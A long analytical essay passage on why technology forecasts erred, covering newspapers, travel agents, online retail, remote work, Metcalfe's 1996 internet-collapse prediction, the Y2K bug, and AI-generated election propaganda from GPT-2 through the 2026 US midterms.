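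Newspapers' annual print advertising revenue fell by almost two thirds between 2007 and 2014, from $46.6 billion to $16.4 billion, according to LION Publishers' *Newspapers miss out on huge growth in digital ad revenue*. Their digital advertising revenue grew by only $0.3 billion, to $3.5 billion. The Courier-Herald cites an estimate by the advertising company WPP that print and digital advertising together brought in $8.2 billion in 2025. WPP expected this to fall to $7.8 billion in 2026.

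Newspapers did try to adapt. In *Stop the Presses?*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Cho calculates that the revenue of daily newspapers fell by about $71 billion, or 80 per cent, between 2000 and 2020, from $89 billion in 2020 dollars. Over the same period their online advertising grew from nothing to $3.1 billion, replacing only about 4 per cent of what they lost elsewhere. Subscriptions have held up better, and the Pew Research Center estimates that in 2022 newspapers earned $11.6 billion from circulation and $9.8 billion from advertising. But circulation now brings in more than advertising largely because advertising collapsed. Some large national papers are thriving, including the *New York Times*, whose extinction Crichton had specifically predicted, but local papers can't seek subscribers across a whole country.

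Journalists may have fared better than newspapers. Newspapers employed 71 per cent of American journalists two decades ago and now employ 29 per cent of a total of nearly 42,000. An earlier Medill report, covered in WGLT's *As newspapers close across the U.S., study finds Illinois is hard hit* (2024), found that newspapers had cut 60 per cent of their journalists' positions since 2005. Together, these figures imply that other employers added almost as many jobs for journalists as newspapers cut. That estimate is probably too optimistic, as the figures come from different years and the result is very sensitive to them. If newspapers actually cut 70 per cent of the positions, other employers replaced slightly less than half of the lost jobs.

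Either way, the new jobs did little for the 212 counties that Medill classes as news deserts, places with no local source of news. Cho describes research suggesting that local governments may have to pay more to borrow where no daily paper covers them, because investors trust them less. So some of the harm has fallen on people who never worked for a newspaper, and a journalist's new job at a national website does not offset it.

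Crichton was wrong mainly about adoption (U), because he expected people to change their habits a decade or more before they did. The eventual shock to local papers was about as bad as the pessimists feared, and adaptation (A) was weak. Stoll was wrong about the shock itself.

### Travel agents

Press wrote in 1994 that travel agencies "may disappear" if online shopping became substantial. Online shopping did become substantial, and US employment of travel agents roughly halved between 2000 and the mid-2010s, but the trade survived.

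Before the web, travellers needed an agent largely because agents had access to the airlines' reservation systems. Airlines paid agents a commission on each ticket. Booking websites gave the public the same fares and timetables, so airlines had little reason to keep paying agents to look them up. American carriers capped commissions in 1995 and had largely stopped paying them on domestic tickets by 2002, so agents lost income even on the tickets they still sold. But the first caps came before many people could book online, so the internet wasn't the only cause.

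The remaining agents mostly sell cruises, group tours, complicated itineraries and business travel, and many now charge customers a fee. A website could replace an agent who sold a return ticket to Chicago much more easily than one who arranged a honeymoon in four countries. Press overestimated capability (K) because he treated the agency's work as a single task. The shift to fees and complicated trips counts as adaptation, but only for the agents who stayed. As with the factory workers displaced by Chinese imports, we can't tell from the number of surviving jobs how the people who left fared.

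### Shops

Forecasts of online shopping are easier to check because they gave sums and dates. In 1999 the research firm Forrester predicted in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* that Americans would spend more than $184 billion online in 2004. A year later, when its own analyst said internet retailers were already "dropping like flies", the firm forecast $269 billion for 2005.

Total US retail sales were about $3.5 trillion in 2004 and $3.7 trillion in 2005, so Forrester expected online sales to make up roughly 5.3 per cent of the total in 2004 and 7.3 per cent in 2005. The official series, in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, averages 2.1 per cent for 2004 and 2.5 per cent for 2005. Online sales reached 5.3 per cent in 2012 and 7.3 per cent in late 2015, eight and ten years later than forecast.

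The comparison is a little unfair to Forrester. The official figures leave out online travel services and ticket agencies, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), while Forrester's forecast for Europe, at least, included leisure travel. Still, online travel sales would have had to exceed all other online shopping combined to account for the gap.

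Forrester expected the number of households shopping online to level off at around 50 million after 2004, with most later growth coming from each household spending more as people began to buy things they needed repeatedly, such as groceries. It forecast that average spending per household would rise from $1,167 in 1999 to $3,738 in 2004. The technology didn't prevent that, since people could already order groceries online in 1999, but most kept buying them in shops.

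Nordqvist's *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (2026) puts the online share at 17.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2026. Online sales also accounted for almost a third of the growth in retail spending over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Yet three decades after Stoll's article, more than 80 per cent of sales still happen offline. Slow adoption explains most of the error in the forecasts that shops would become obsolete, without assuming that shopkeepers adapted unusually well. Sclove's narrower prediction about small downtown shops is harder to judge, because the national share doesn't separate small shops from large chains, and sales on a chain's own website also count as online.

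### Working from home

Forecasts of home working are older than the web. According to Fortune (2024), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke suggested in a 1964 BBC broadcast that telecommunications would be so good by 2000 that the city would hardly exist. The economist Frank Schiff argued in the *Washington Post* in 1979 that working at home could save petrol. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, Roy Amara's organisation, told the US National Science Foundation that people would do much of their work at a computer terminal at home, according to *Internet predictions from 1982*.

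Forecasts of telecommuting multiplied in the 1990s. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, said in 1991 that telecommuting was still "minuscule" but expected it to become more attractive once networks could carry good pictures and sound. The trend forecaster Gerald Celente said in 1993 that the computer would increasingly replace the commuter. In 1995 Bill Gates wrote, in a passage preserved by Elon University, that more than 7 million Americans had telecommuted the year before. That was between 5 and 6 per cent of people with jobs.

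A quarter of a century later, the proportion had barely moved, with about 6 per cent of American workers mainly working at home in 2019, by the Census Bureau's count. Gates's figure probably included more people who worked at home only part of the time, so there may have been some growth. Meanwhile, networks had improved beyond anything Dertouzos described. If poor pictures and sound had been the main obstacle, home working should have taken off in the 2000s.

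The other obstacles were mostly matters of custom and management, and Schiff had already listed them in 1979. Employers would ask how they could tell whether people at home were working, staff would miss contact with colleagues, and homes were full of distractions. Stoll made much the same case in 1995, adding that isolation would make workers less loyal and that telecommuting might suit only jobs such as data entry and telephone sales. Daniels (2021), in *An economist predicted work from home in 1979. Here’s what he expected*, notes that Schiff's answers to these objections closely match what employers began to learn in 2020. But for 40 years few employers had a reason to test those answers. A company that sent its staff home would have taken a risk that its competitors didn't, and a worker who asked to work there might have looked uncommitted.

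When the pandemic closed offices, most paid working days in the United States shifted to the home within weeks. Gates had thought that almost every business would need to re-examine its structure and find new ways to judge the quality of people's work. Most companies sent everyone home before working out how to manage them there.

The table compares home working with online shopping, which the pandemic also forced on people. The home-working figures are rounded estimates from surveys by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues.

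| Measure, United States | 2019 | Spring 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paid days worked at home | About 7% | About 60% | Slightly over 25% |
| Online share of retail sales | 10.6% | 16.3% | 16.4% |

Home working fell by more than half after 2020 but stayed at well over three times its pre-pandemic level. The online share of shopping rose by 4.4 percentage points in a single quarter, as much as in the previous four years, but then stalled and didn't return to its 2020 peak until 2025. If it had kept growing at its pace from 2017 to 2019, it would have been about 17.6 per cent at the start of 2026, compared with the actual 16.9 per cent. The pandemic brought several years of growth forward, but there is no sign that it permanently raised the online share.

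The difference probably arose because shoppers had been free to buy online for two decades, and those who still went to shops mostly preferred to. Many office workers, by contrast, wanted to work at home and could have done their jobs there, but they needed their employers to agree. Employers needed evidence that only a large trial could provide, and they still had that evidence after the trial ended.

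Slow adoption can end suddenly, so past slowness is weak evidence of future slowness. A forecast that extended the nearly flat trend in home working from 1994 to 2019 would have been wrong by a factor of about eight the following spring. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* (2010) came close to making such a forecast. It observed that people had been predicting for about two centuries that better communication would reduce travel, and had always been wrong. It allowed for "major upsets", but its example was an astronomical rise in fuel prices.

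The technology for remote work had also improved while adoption stood still, which made the eventual jump larger. If offices had closed in 1995, when most homes had dial-up or no internet, far fewer people could have kept working. By 2020 fast connections, video calls and shared documents were already in place, and employers only had to let staff use them.

The telework forecasters were therefore right about what the technology could do, at least for the later part of the period, but wrong about adoption for decades. Clarke also overestimated the direct effect, since cities still exist even though people spend more than a quarter of working days at home.

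## Two predicted breakdowns, the internet in 1996 and the year 2000 bug

In the 1990s, two warnings of technological breakdown had firm dates. Robert Metcalfe predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996, and many engineers and officials feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. In both cases, engineers did a great deal of work and little went wrong, so either the danger was exaggerated or the work removed it.

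### Metcalfe's forecast

Metcalfe invented Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers within a building, and founded the networking company 3Com. In December 1995 he wrote in the trade paper *InfoWorld* that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University counts 11 reasons in the column. The most concrete was a lack of capacity. News of the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial had recently congested the network, and Metcalfe thought its protocols handled overload badly. Because providers charged a flat fee, he didn't believe they could ever pay for the capacity needed for further growth. He also expected security breaches to drive serious users away, and local telephone companies to neglect faster connections.

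Some of these reasons conflict, since a network that people are leaving needs less capacity. Metcalfe expected growth to stop, but Coffman and Odlyzko estimate in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that traffic on the public internet in the United States grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, after roughly doubling each year in the early 1990s. The load was therefore far heavier than he had assumed.

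Large outages did occur in 1996. In June an engineer at the provider Netcom mistakenly typed an ampersand into a router, and 400,000 customers lost access for 13 hours. Metcalfe (1996), in *InfoWorld Column on Netcom-Cisco Ampersand Collapse*, multiplied the two numbers to get a loss of 5.2 million user-hours. In August, America Online went down for 19 hours during routine maintenance, although one analyst blamed the company's failure to keep up with its growth (CBS News, *The day America Online went offline in 1996*). Metcalfe put that loss at 118 million user-hours.

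Whether these outages counted as a collapse depended on the definition. In July 1996 Metcalfe proposed calling an outage a collapse if more than 50,000 people lost access for over an hour, and by that standard his forecast had already come true. He later judged the forecast by a much stricter standard, a single outage of a billion user-hours, which he called a "gigalapse". About 60 million people were online, so all of them would have had to lose access for nearly 17 hours. America Online's failure amounted to 12 per cent of a gigalapse.

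In April 1997 Metcalfe admitted defeat at a conference in California. He offered to eat a cake decorated to look like his column, but the audience booed. He then blended the column itself with water and ate the pulp (The 1995 Blog, *Prediction of the year, 1995*, 2015). In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told network operators that he had been wrong and "we were lucky", but maintained that providers cooperated too little.

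### Why the internet held up

Flat fees didn't stop providers from investing. In March 1996 the telephone company MCI announced it was raising the speed of its main internet lines from 45 to 155 megabits per second, according to a mailing-list message quoted by Miller (1996). By January 1997 the speed had reached 622 megabits per second, almost 14 times the original, and Lightwave's *MCI Corp., Washington, DC, has completed a $60 million investment* (1997) puts MCI's traffic growth at nearly 30 per cent a month. A month later, UUNET (1997), then the largest provider, announced that it and its parent company would spend about $300 million to more than quadruple its capacity. The companies were adapting to win customers, and there is no sign that they invested because of Metcalfe's column, so his forecast probably wasn't self-defeating.

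Capacity did sometimes run short. In an exchange among network engineers preserved in *off-topic* (Young, 2010), one participant recalls that switches at major exchange points were jamming in late 1996 and "regularly" bringing down the internet. In the same exchange, Andrew Odlyzko reports that a shortage of equipment and lines helped to slow the growth of traffic in 1997. That shortage was the closest thing to a test of Metcalfe's argument, and it led to slower growth rather than a general collapse.

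Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, points out that the internet is a collection of separate networks, so one provider can fail, as Netcom did, without taking down the rest. That structure was in place before the forecast, so Metcalfe exaggerated the initial shock. He also underestimated adaptation, because the network of 1995 couldn't have carried 100 times the traffic without further investment. But even without that investment, the likely result was a slow internet that fewer people bothered to join, rather than a collapse. Metcalfe's larger error was probably about the shock, though in early 1997 Bradner wasn't sure that providers could keep ahead of demand.

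### How the year 2000 bug worked

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so 1998 became 98. Many assumed that nobody would still be running their programs in 2000.

Suppose that in 1997 a bank issues a credit card that expires in 2000. A shop's card machine checks that the expiry year is no earlier than the current year. If the machine uses only the last two digits of each year, it compares 00 with 97 and rejects the card as expired. According to an article in the Gulf Times, a tenth of Visa's card machines couldn't handle cards expiring after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards until the machines worked. Two-digit years also caused errors in subtraction. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 would calculate 00 − 60 and get −60.

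The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and used a pivot year to determine the century. With a pivot of 30, for example, a program treated 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The quickest fix was to set the computer's clock back, which only postponed the problem.

### What people expected and what failed

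The bug was real in old accounting software on mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments used. The most frightening forecasts were that it would also affect chips inside lifts, power stations and telephone exchanges, and that one failure would set off others. In 1998 the investigative arm of the US Congress warned that "critical services could be severely disrupted", in testimony quoted by the Co-Intelligence Institute. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) admitted that it couldn't predict what would happen because the data didn't exist.

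Official forecasts were much calmer by the end of 1999. President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. These late forecasts were right. Most of the failed forecasts were older or came from people who didn't believe the repairs would be finished in time.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug, and other estimates ran as high as $225 billion. Estimates for the whole world ranged from roughly $200 billion to $500 billion. There was no agreed way of counting, and some of the money went on new computers that organisations would have bought later anyway.

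*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of faults from around the world, most of them minor. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and an English registry office recorded 1900 on birth certificates. The most serious American failure was probably in a ground station for military intelligence satellites. The committee couldn't confirm every report or be sure the bug was responsible, and it noted that companies had no incentive to publicise faults they had quickly fixed.

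The preparations caused some of the damage. New software meant to prevent date errors filled the government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory with mistakes. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, filed for bankruptcy protection and partly blamed the unexpected cost of its year 2000 work.

### Places that did little

If repairs prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered one. The economist John Quiggin points to Italy, where the official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and repairs were limited to critical systems. A British advisory group told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Italy's faults included court computers in Naples and Venice, problems in the governments of 20 small towns and some telephone billing errors. Many small American businesses also prepared little, and few of them reported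 trouble.

Quiggin argues that the evidence was clear before 2000 began. Many programs work with future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so the consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of failures to occur in 1999. That implied about twice as many in 2000. But no critical system had failed in 1999, so the same ratio implied that none would fail in 2000. This is a good argument against starting a huge repair programme in mid-1999, but weaker evidence about what would have happened with no repairs, since many large organisations had been making repairs for years by then.

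Officials replied, among other things, that less prepared countries relied less on computers and were, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts it, "more used to coping when things go wrong". That may be true of poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older mainframes should have had more trouble. That argument doesn't apply to small firms, because most had never owned a mainframe.

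A better reply is that late starters paid less for the same repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, reports that repairing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and later fell to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. Its index of national spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems, runs from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, or 159 times as much. If "a few pennies" means three cents, the price fell by a factor of between 33 and 67. Even if Sweden had paid 1996 prices for everything and Bulgaria had paid the lowest prices, Bulgaria would have done only about a fifth to two fifths as much repair per system. Falling prices could therefore explain much of the difference in spending, but not all of it.

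Suppliers also helped unprepared firms. The maker of CyberCash, a program for taking card payments, offered a free upgrade, and some merchants who didn't install it charged their customers twice. Multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad and pushed the host countries to prepare.

Finally, organisations could repair a system after it failed. Before New Year, more than 70 per cent of companies in surveys said they had already had a date fault, and the public had noticed almost none of these faults. Officials used this to explain why small firms had reported so little trouble, but it also supports Quiggin's recommendation to "fix on failure" for most systems. Both sides therefore thought that organisations could adapt quickly, but they disagreed about how much of the work had to be done in advance.

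Preparation seems to have reduced the number of faults. The Senate committee's list includes malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of France's small businesses, compared with computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, where the official campaign had been more vigorous. If those figures are comparable, which is doubtful, better preparation might have prevented two thirds of the French failures, although these caused no national crisis.

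The Gambia did worse, with power cuts and faults in transport, customs and tax systems. *Rankin On Thursday* treats these failures as proof that the year 2000 problem existed. They are some evidence that neglected systems could fail, but a poor guide to what would have happened in a large, rich economy.

### How far the comparison settles the question

Forecasts exaggerated the shock from embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the expected rate to 0.001 per cent, so the earlier figure was at least 2,000 times too high. The chips that did fail often recorded a wrong date without interrupting service. Small firms' ordinary office systems also posed little danger, because the firms could usually fix them quickly or work by hand for a while.

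The comparison doesn't show what would have happened to the main systems of banks, pension funds and governments without repairs. Even Italy worked on its critical systems, so there is no good example of a rich country that left them alone. The Cooperation Center believed that many financial systems would have stopped completely. A bank with thousands of faults in connected programs might have needed weeks to recover, far longer than a shop restarting one computer. Quiggin also favoured advance repairs to the few systems that had to run continuously, but he objected to the money spent on almost everything else.

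He was probably right, on the available evidence, that much of that money was wasted. The forecasts of general breakdown were wrong mainly about the shock, but they also underestimated how quickly people could repair ordinary faults. Early adaptation may well have prevented serious harm to the large financial systems, but nobody can say how much.

Hindsight also makes the early spending look worse than it was. In 1996 nobody knew which power stations or telephone exchanges contained vulnerable chips, and the first organisations to test them produced results that everyone else could use. Quiggin asks whether Australia should have copied Italy and let others do this work. That might have saved Australia money, but if every country had waited, there would have been no test results or cheap tools to use.

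### When a warning leads to preparation

The year 2000 bug was unusually easy to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, and no government or company could postpone it. Programmers knew what kind of fault to look for, and could often test a system by setting its clock forward. Factory workers in the trade shock had no such date to plan around and no standard way to replace a lost career.

Computer owners also had good reason to pay for repairs, because system failures would hurt them and might lead customers to sue. Failures in a supplier's systems could still disrupt an organisation that had repaired its own, so large organisations checked on one another. Congress made this easier in 1998 by limiting the liability of companies that shared information about the bug in good faith.

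These same incentives encouraged waste. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money but might take the blame for any failure, while one who repaired everything ran almost no risk. He thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries spent so heavily.

Metcalfe's warning was much vaguer. He gave a year but no particular fault that engineers could find and remove. One of his proposed remedies was for competing providers to analyse and prevent outages together, but no single company was responsible for that work or could charge for it. He doubted that the main North American group of network operators would take such analysis seriously, and quoted one participant as saying, "This is the 'net, people, deal with it." By contrast, each provider could build and sell extra capacity by itself.

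## AI-written propaganda, from GPT-2 to recent elections

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back a new language model, GPT-2, to give people time to prepare for it, whereas engineers preparing for the year 2000 had to repair systems that were already in use. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and fill social media with fake posts.

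OpenAI gave no date or size for this harm, so its warning can't be scored. But others made similar warnings as AI improved, some with dates, so the same fear can be followed through several generations of the technology.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions. In May 2019 it said it would release the larger ones in stages and look for misuse after each release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a ten-point scale.

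| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step doubled the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, but barely raised the score. That made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version, despite two discouraging results. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and one post in 100 was written by a machine, people would have written about five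 in six of the flagged posts.

In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found minimal evidence of it. Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no code or working attempts. It admitted it couldn't see every threat.

The delay probably doesn't explain why there was no flood of propaganda. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outsiders reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and from November anyone could download the full version. Yet Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that people also feared AI fakes before the 2020 US election, and that those fears did not come true.

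GPT-2 also wasn't very good. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Its limited capability (K) was enough to explain why so little happened in 2019. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, praised the gradual release but doubted that it deserved "all the fanfare", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual release as a way to gain experience before the field had to handle riskier research.

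### Kokotajlo's scenario

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, described year by year how he expected AI to develop. Much of what he wrote about the technology held up well. His forecast of propaganda was far more specific than OpenAI's, and it mostly failed.

In his story, by 2024 Russia and other states use language models to produce much more online propaganda, and fake accounts run by AI promote much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit. Political campaigns train models on opinion polls, rewarding text that moves the average reader towards a chosen view, and chatbots nudge their users too. By 2026 various countries have passed patchy, poorly enforced rules, and the internet has split into territories controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people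 stay in one territory and adopt the opinions promoted there. A Christian coalition has its own email program, social network and payment processor.

Kokotajlo called this his best guess and expected events to diverge from it quickly. Soon after he wrote it, Katja Grace, another AI researcher, pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans got their news from social media, since many people over 40 relied on television, radio and print. Kokotajlo added her objection to the essay.

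### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and warnings about AI multiplied. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said that deepfakes of politicians (realistic AI imitations) could act like "an atomic bomb" on voters' preferences, as Calvet-Bademunt recounts. In one large survey of AI researchers, 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

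Afterwards Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from the year's elections worldwide. They judged that 39 were not meant to deceive. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that a video editor, actor or impersonator could have made any of the other 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the misinformation it documented about the US election.

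The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached similar conclusions. Its researchers looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, and found AI interference in 19 (King's College London, 2024). They later found 16 confirmed cases of AI fakes going viral during Britain's general election, and concluded that AI had no meaningful effect on the British, French or European Parliament results (The IET, 2024). The institute found that the volume was far higher in the United States, though still moderate, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024). In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told the British Parliament that the institute had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any result that year.

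Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections.

These counts include only what somebody noticed. Fact-checkers notice a startling video but may miss a thousand ordinary-looking comments written by a language model. OpenAI in 2019 and Kokotajlo in 2021 were worried largely about text, so the counts are weaker evidence about their warnings than about fears of deepfakes.

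### The elections of 2025 and 2026

The evidence for 2025 is thinner. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that nobody has comprehensive data on that year's election deepfakes, because news coverage declined. Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) describes financial scams, attempts to keep voters at home, and efforts to plant false information in the data that chatbots use. Campaigns also began to use AI more openly. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes a candidate for lieutenant governor in Virginia who debated an AI version of his opponent. She had turned down a real debate, and she won the election.

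American campaigns then adopted AI quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 elections. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified 164 AI-generated advertisements by early September 2026. By October there were 220, and spending on them had reached $137 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the November vote. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 per cent of the advertisements. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, laughing at a card that read "Death to America", according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

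Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame a patchwork of state laws, much as Kokotajlo had predicted.

Most of the $187 million paid for showing the advertisements to voters, which AI doesn't make cheaper. In October, spending averaged about $620,000 per AI advertisement. The total was still a small part of political advertising, which the tracking company AdImpact had expected to reach about $10.8 billion for the whole election cycle. Spending measures adoption (U) but doesn't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

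Covert propaganda also continued. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. It had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets had published the material. The operation was very close to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, but 100 articles are a tiny addition to the world's news.

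### How far chatbots can shift opinions

By 2025, experiments had shown that AI could persuade people. In a study published in *Science* that December, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who had initially disagreed. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use plenty of information raised it by up to 27 per cent. Both methods also made the models less accurate.

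Opinions of candidates were harder to change. In a study in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the 2024 US presidential race, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

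These effects are large by the standards of political advertising. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, and the effect on turnout was small.

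But the people in the chatbot experiments had been paid to take part, and a campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation. Suppose 2 per cent of voters talked to a partisan chatbot, each moved 4 points, and 40 per cent of that shift lasted until election day. The average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.02 × 4 × 0.4, or about 0.03 points. If 20 per cent talked to one, the shift would be about 0.3 points, which might matter in a very close race. Simon and Altay quote researchers who found that ordinary campaign methods were still easier to expand than persuasion by chatbot. But a commentary published by King's College London argues that propagandists could soon run such conversations at scale.

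So language models had limited capability in 2019, but by 2024 or 2025 that was no longer the main obstacle. Something else must explain most of the later forecasting errors.

### Cheap falsehoods and scarce attention

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the supply of false content never limited propaganda's effect. People look for information that fits what they already believe and are less sceptical when they find it, so a crude fake is good enough for a sympathetic audience, and even a perfect one rarely persuades opponents. Extra fakes also compete for the same limited attention. The direct effect of AI propaganda (X in the four factors) is close to zero if it mostly replaces older fakes that would have worked just as well.

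Their cost estimates are more convincing for single fakes than for the mass persuasion Kokotajlo described. Paying $200 for one doctored video is easy, but 10,000 different messages at that price would cost $2 million, while a language model can write them for almost nothing. The argument about attention still holds, because somebody has to read the messages, but it is weaker where little other information is available. Stockwell warns that local elections are more vulnerable than national ones, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and there are fewer fact-checkers.

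*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, gives a different reason. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because they could lose their reputation or end up in court for hidden deception. Whether people responded to the content depended heavily on social context. On this account, propagandists' caution reduced deceptive use, and quality and price had little to do with it.

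### Slow propagandists

There is good evidence that political campaigns were slow to adopt AI. The American Prospect (2026) reports that in 2024 campaign staff feared a public backlash if they used it, openly or secretly. The rise from about $50,000 to $187 million in two years suggests that this fear faded quickly. But these were paid advertisements for known candidates and causes, so they are weak evidence of how fast covert propagandists adopted the technology.

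In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He said he normally blames slow adoption, because governments, companies and campaigns were slower to misuse the technology than he had feared, then immediately added, "But actually, I think that might not be true." He said he was confused about it and wanted to think more. Earlier in the interview, he had rejected the idea that he generally overestimates how fast AI spreads, since he had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026 and put the actual number in the billions.

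He had another explanation for why the internet didn't split into separate worlds. In 2021 many technology companies were openly moderating political speech, and he had expected AI to make them more effective at it, which would drive their opponents to build rival services. Instead the companies moderated less, and some backed Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. This part of the forecast was wrong because a political trend reversed, and knowing more about AI would not have corrected it.

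### Safeguards, laws and sceptical voters

Some of the experts PolitiFact consulted credited safeguards, laws and public attention for the quiet 2024 election. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the vote, though nobody knows how many of those requests were meant to deceive. In January 2024 up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire had received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The recording took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick on that scale. (A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.)

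Safeguards were probably not the main reason for the lack of harm, because there is little sign of harm where they were missing. Meta released its LLaMA language model openly in 2023, which let people run it without a company watching, but Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence that anyone had used it to persuade voters on a large scale. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one, which American chatbot rules are unlikely to explain.

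Some of the protection also predated the forecasts. Rules against deceptive robocalls had existed for years. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news and tend to be too sceptical of true news. A forecaster could have taken such resistance into account, so most of it belongs in the estimate of the initial shock.

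Adaptation (A) therefore explains some individual cases better than it explains the general result. It may become more important as campaigns use AI more. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) describes leading AI companies adopting an old method for the 2026 midterms. In tests that year by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, most chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, even their own.

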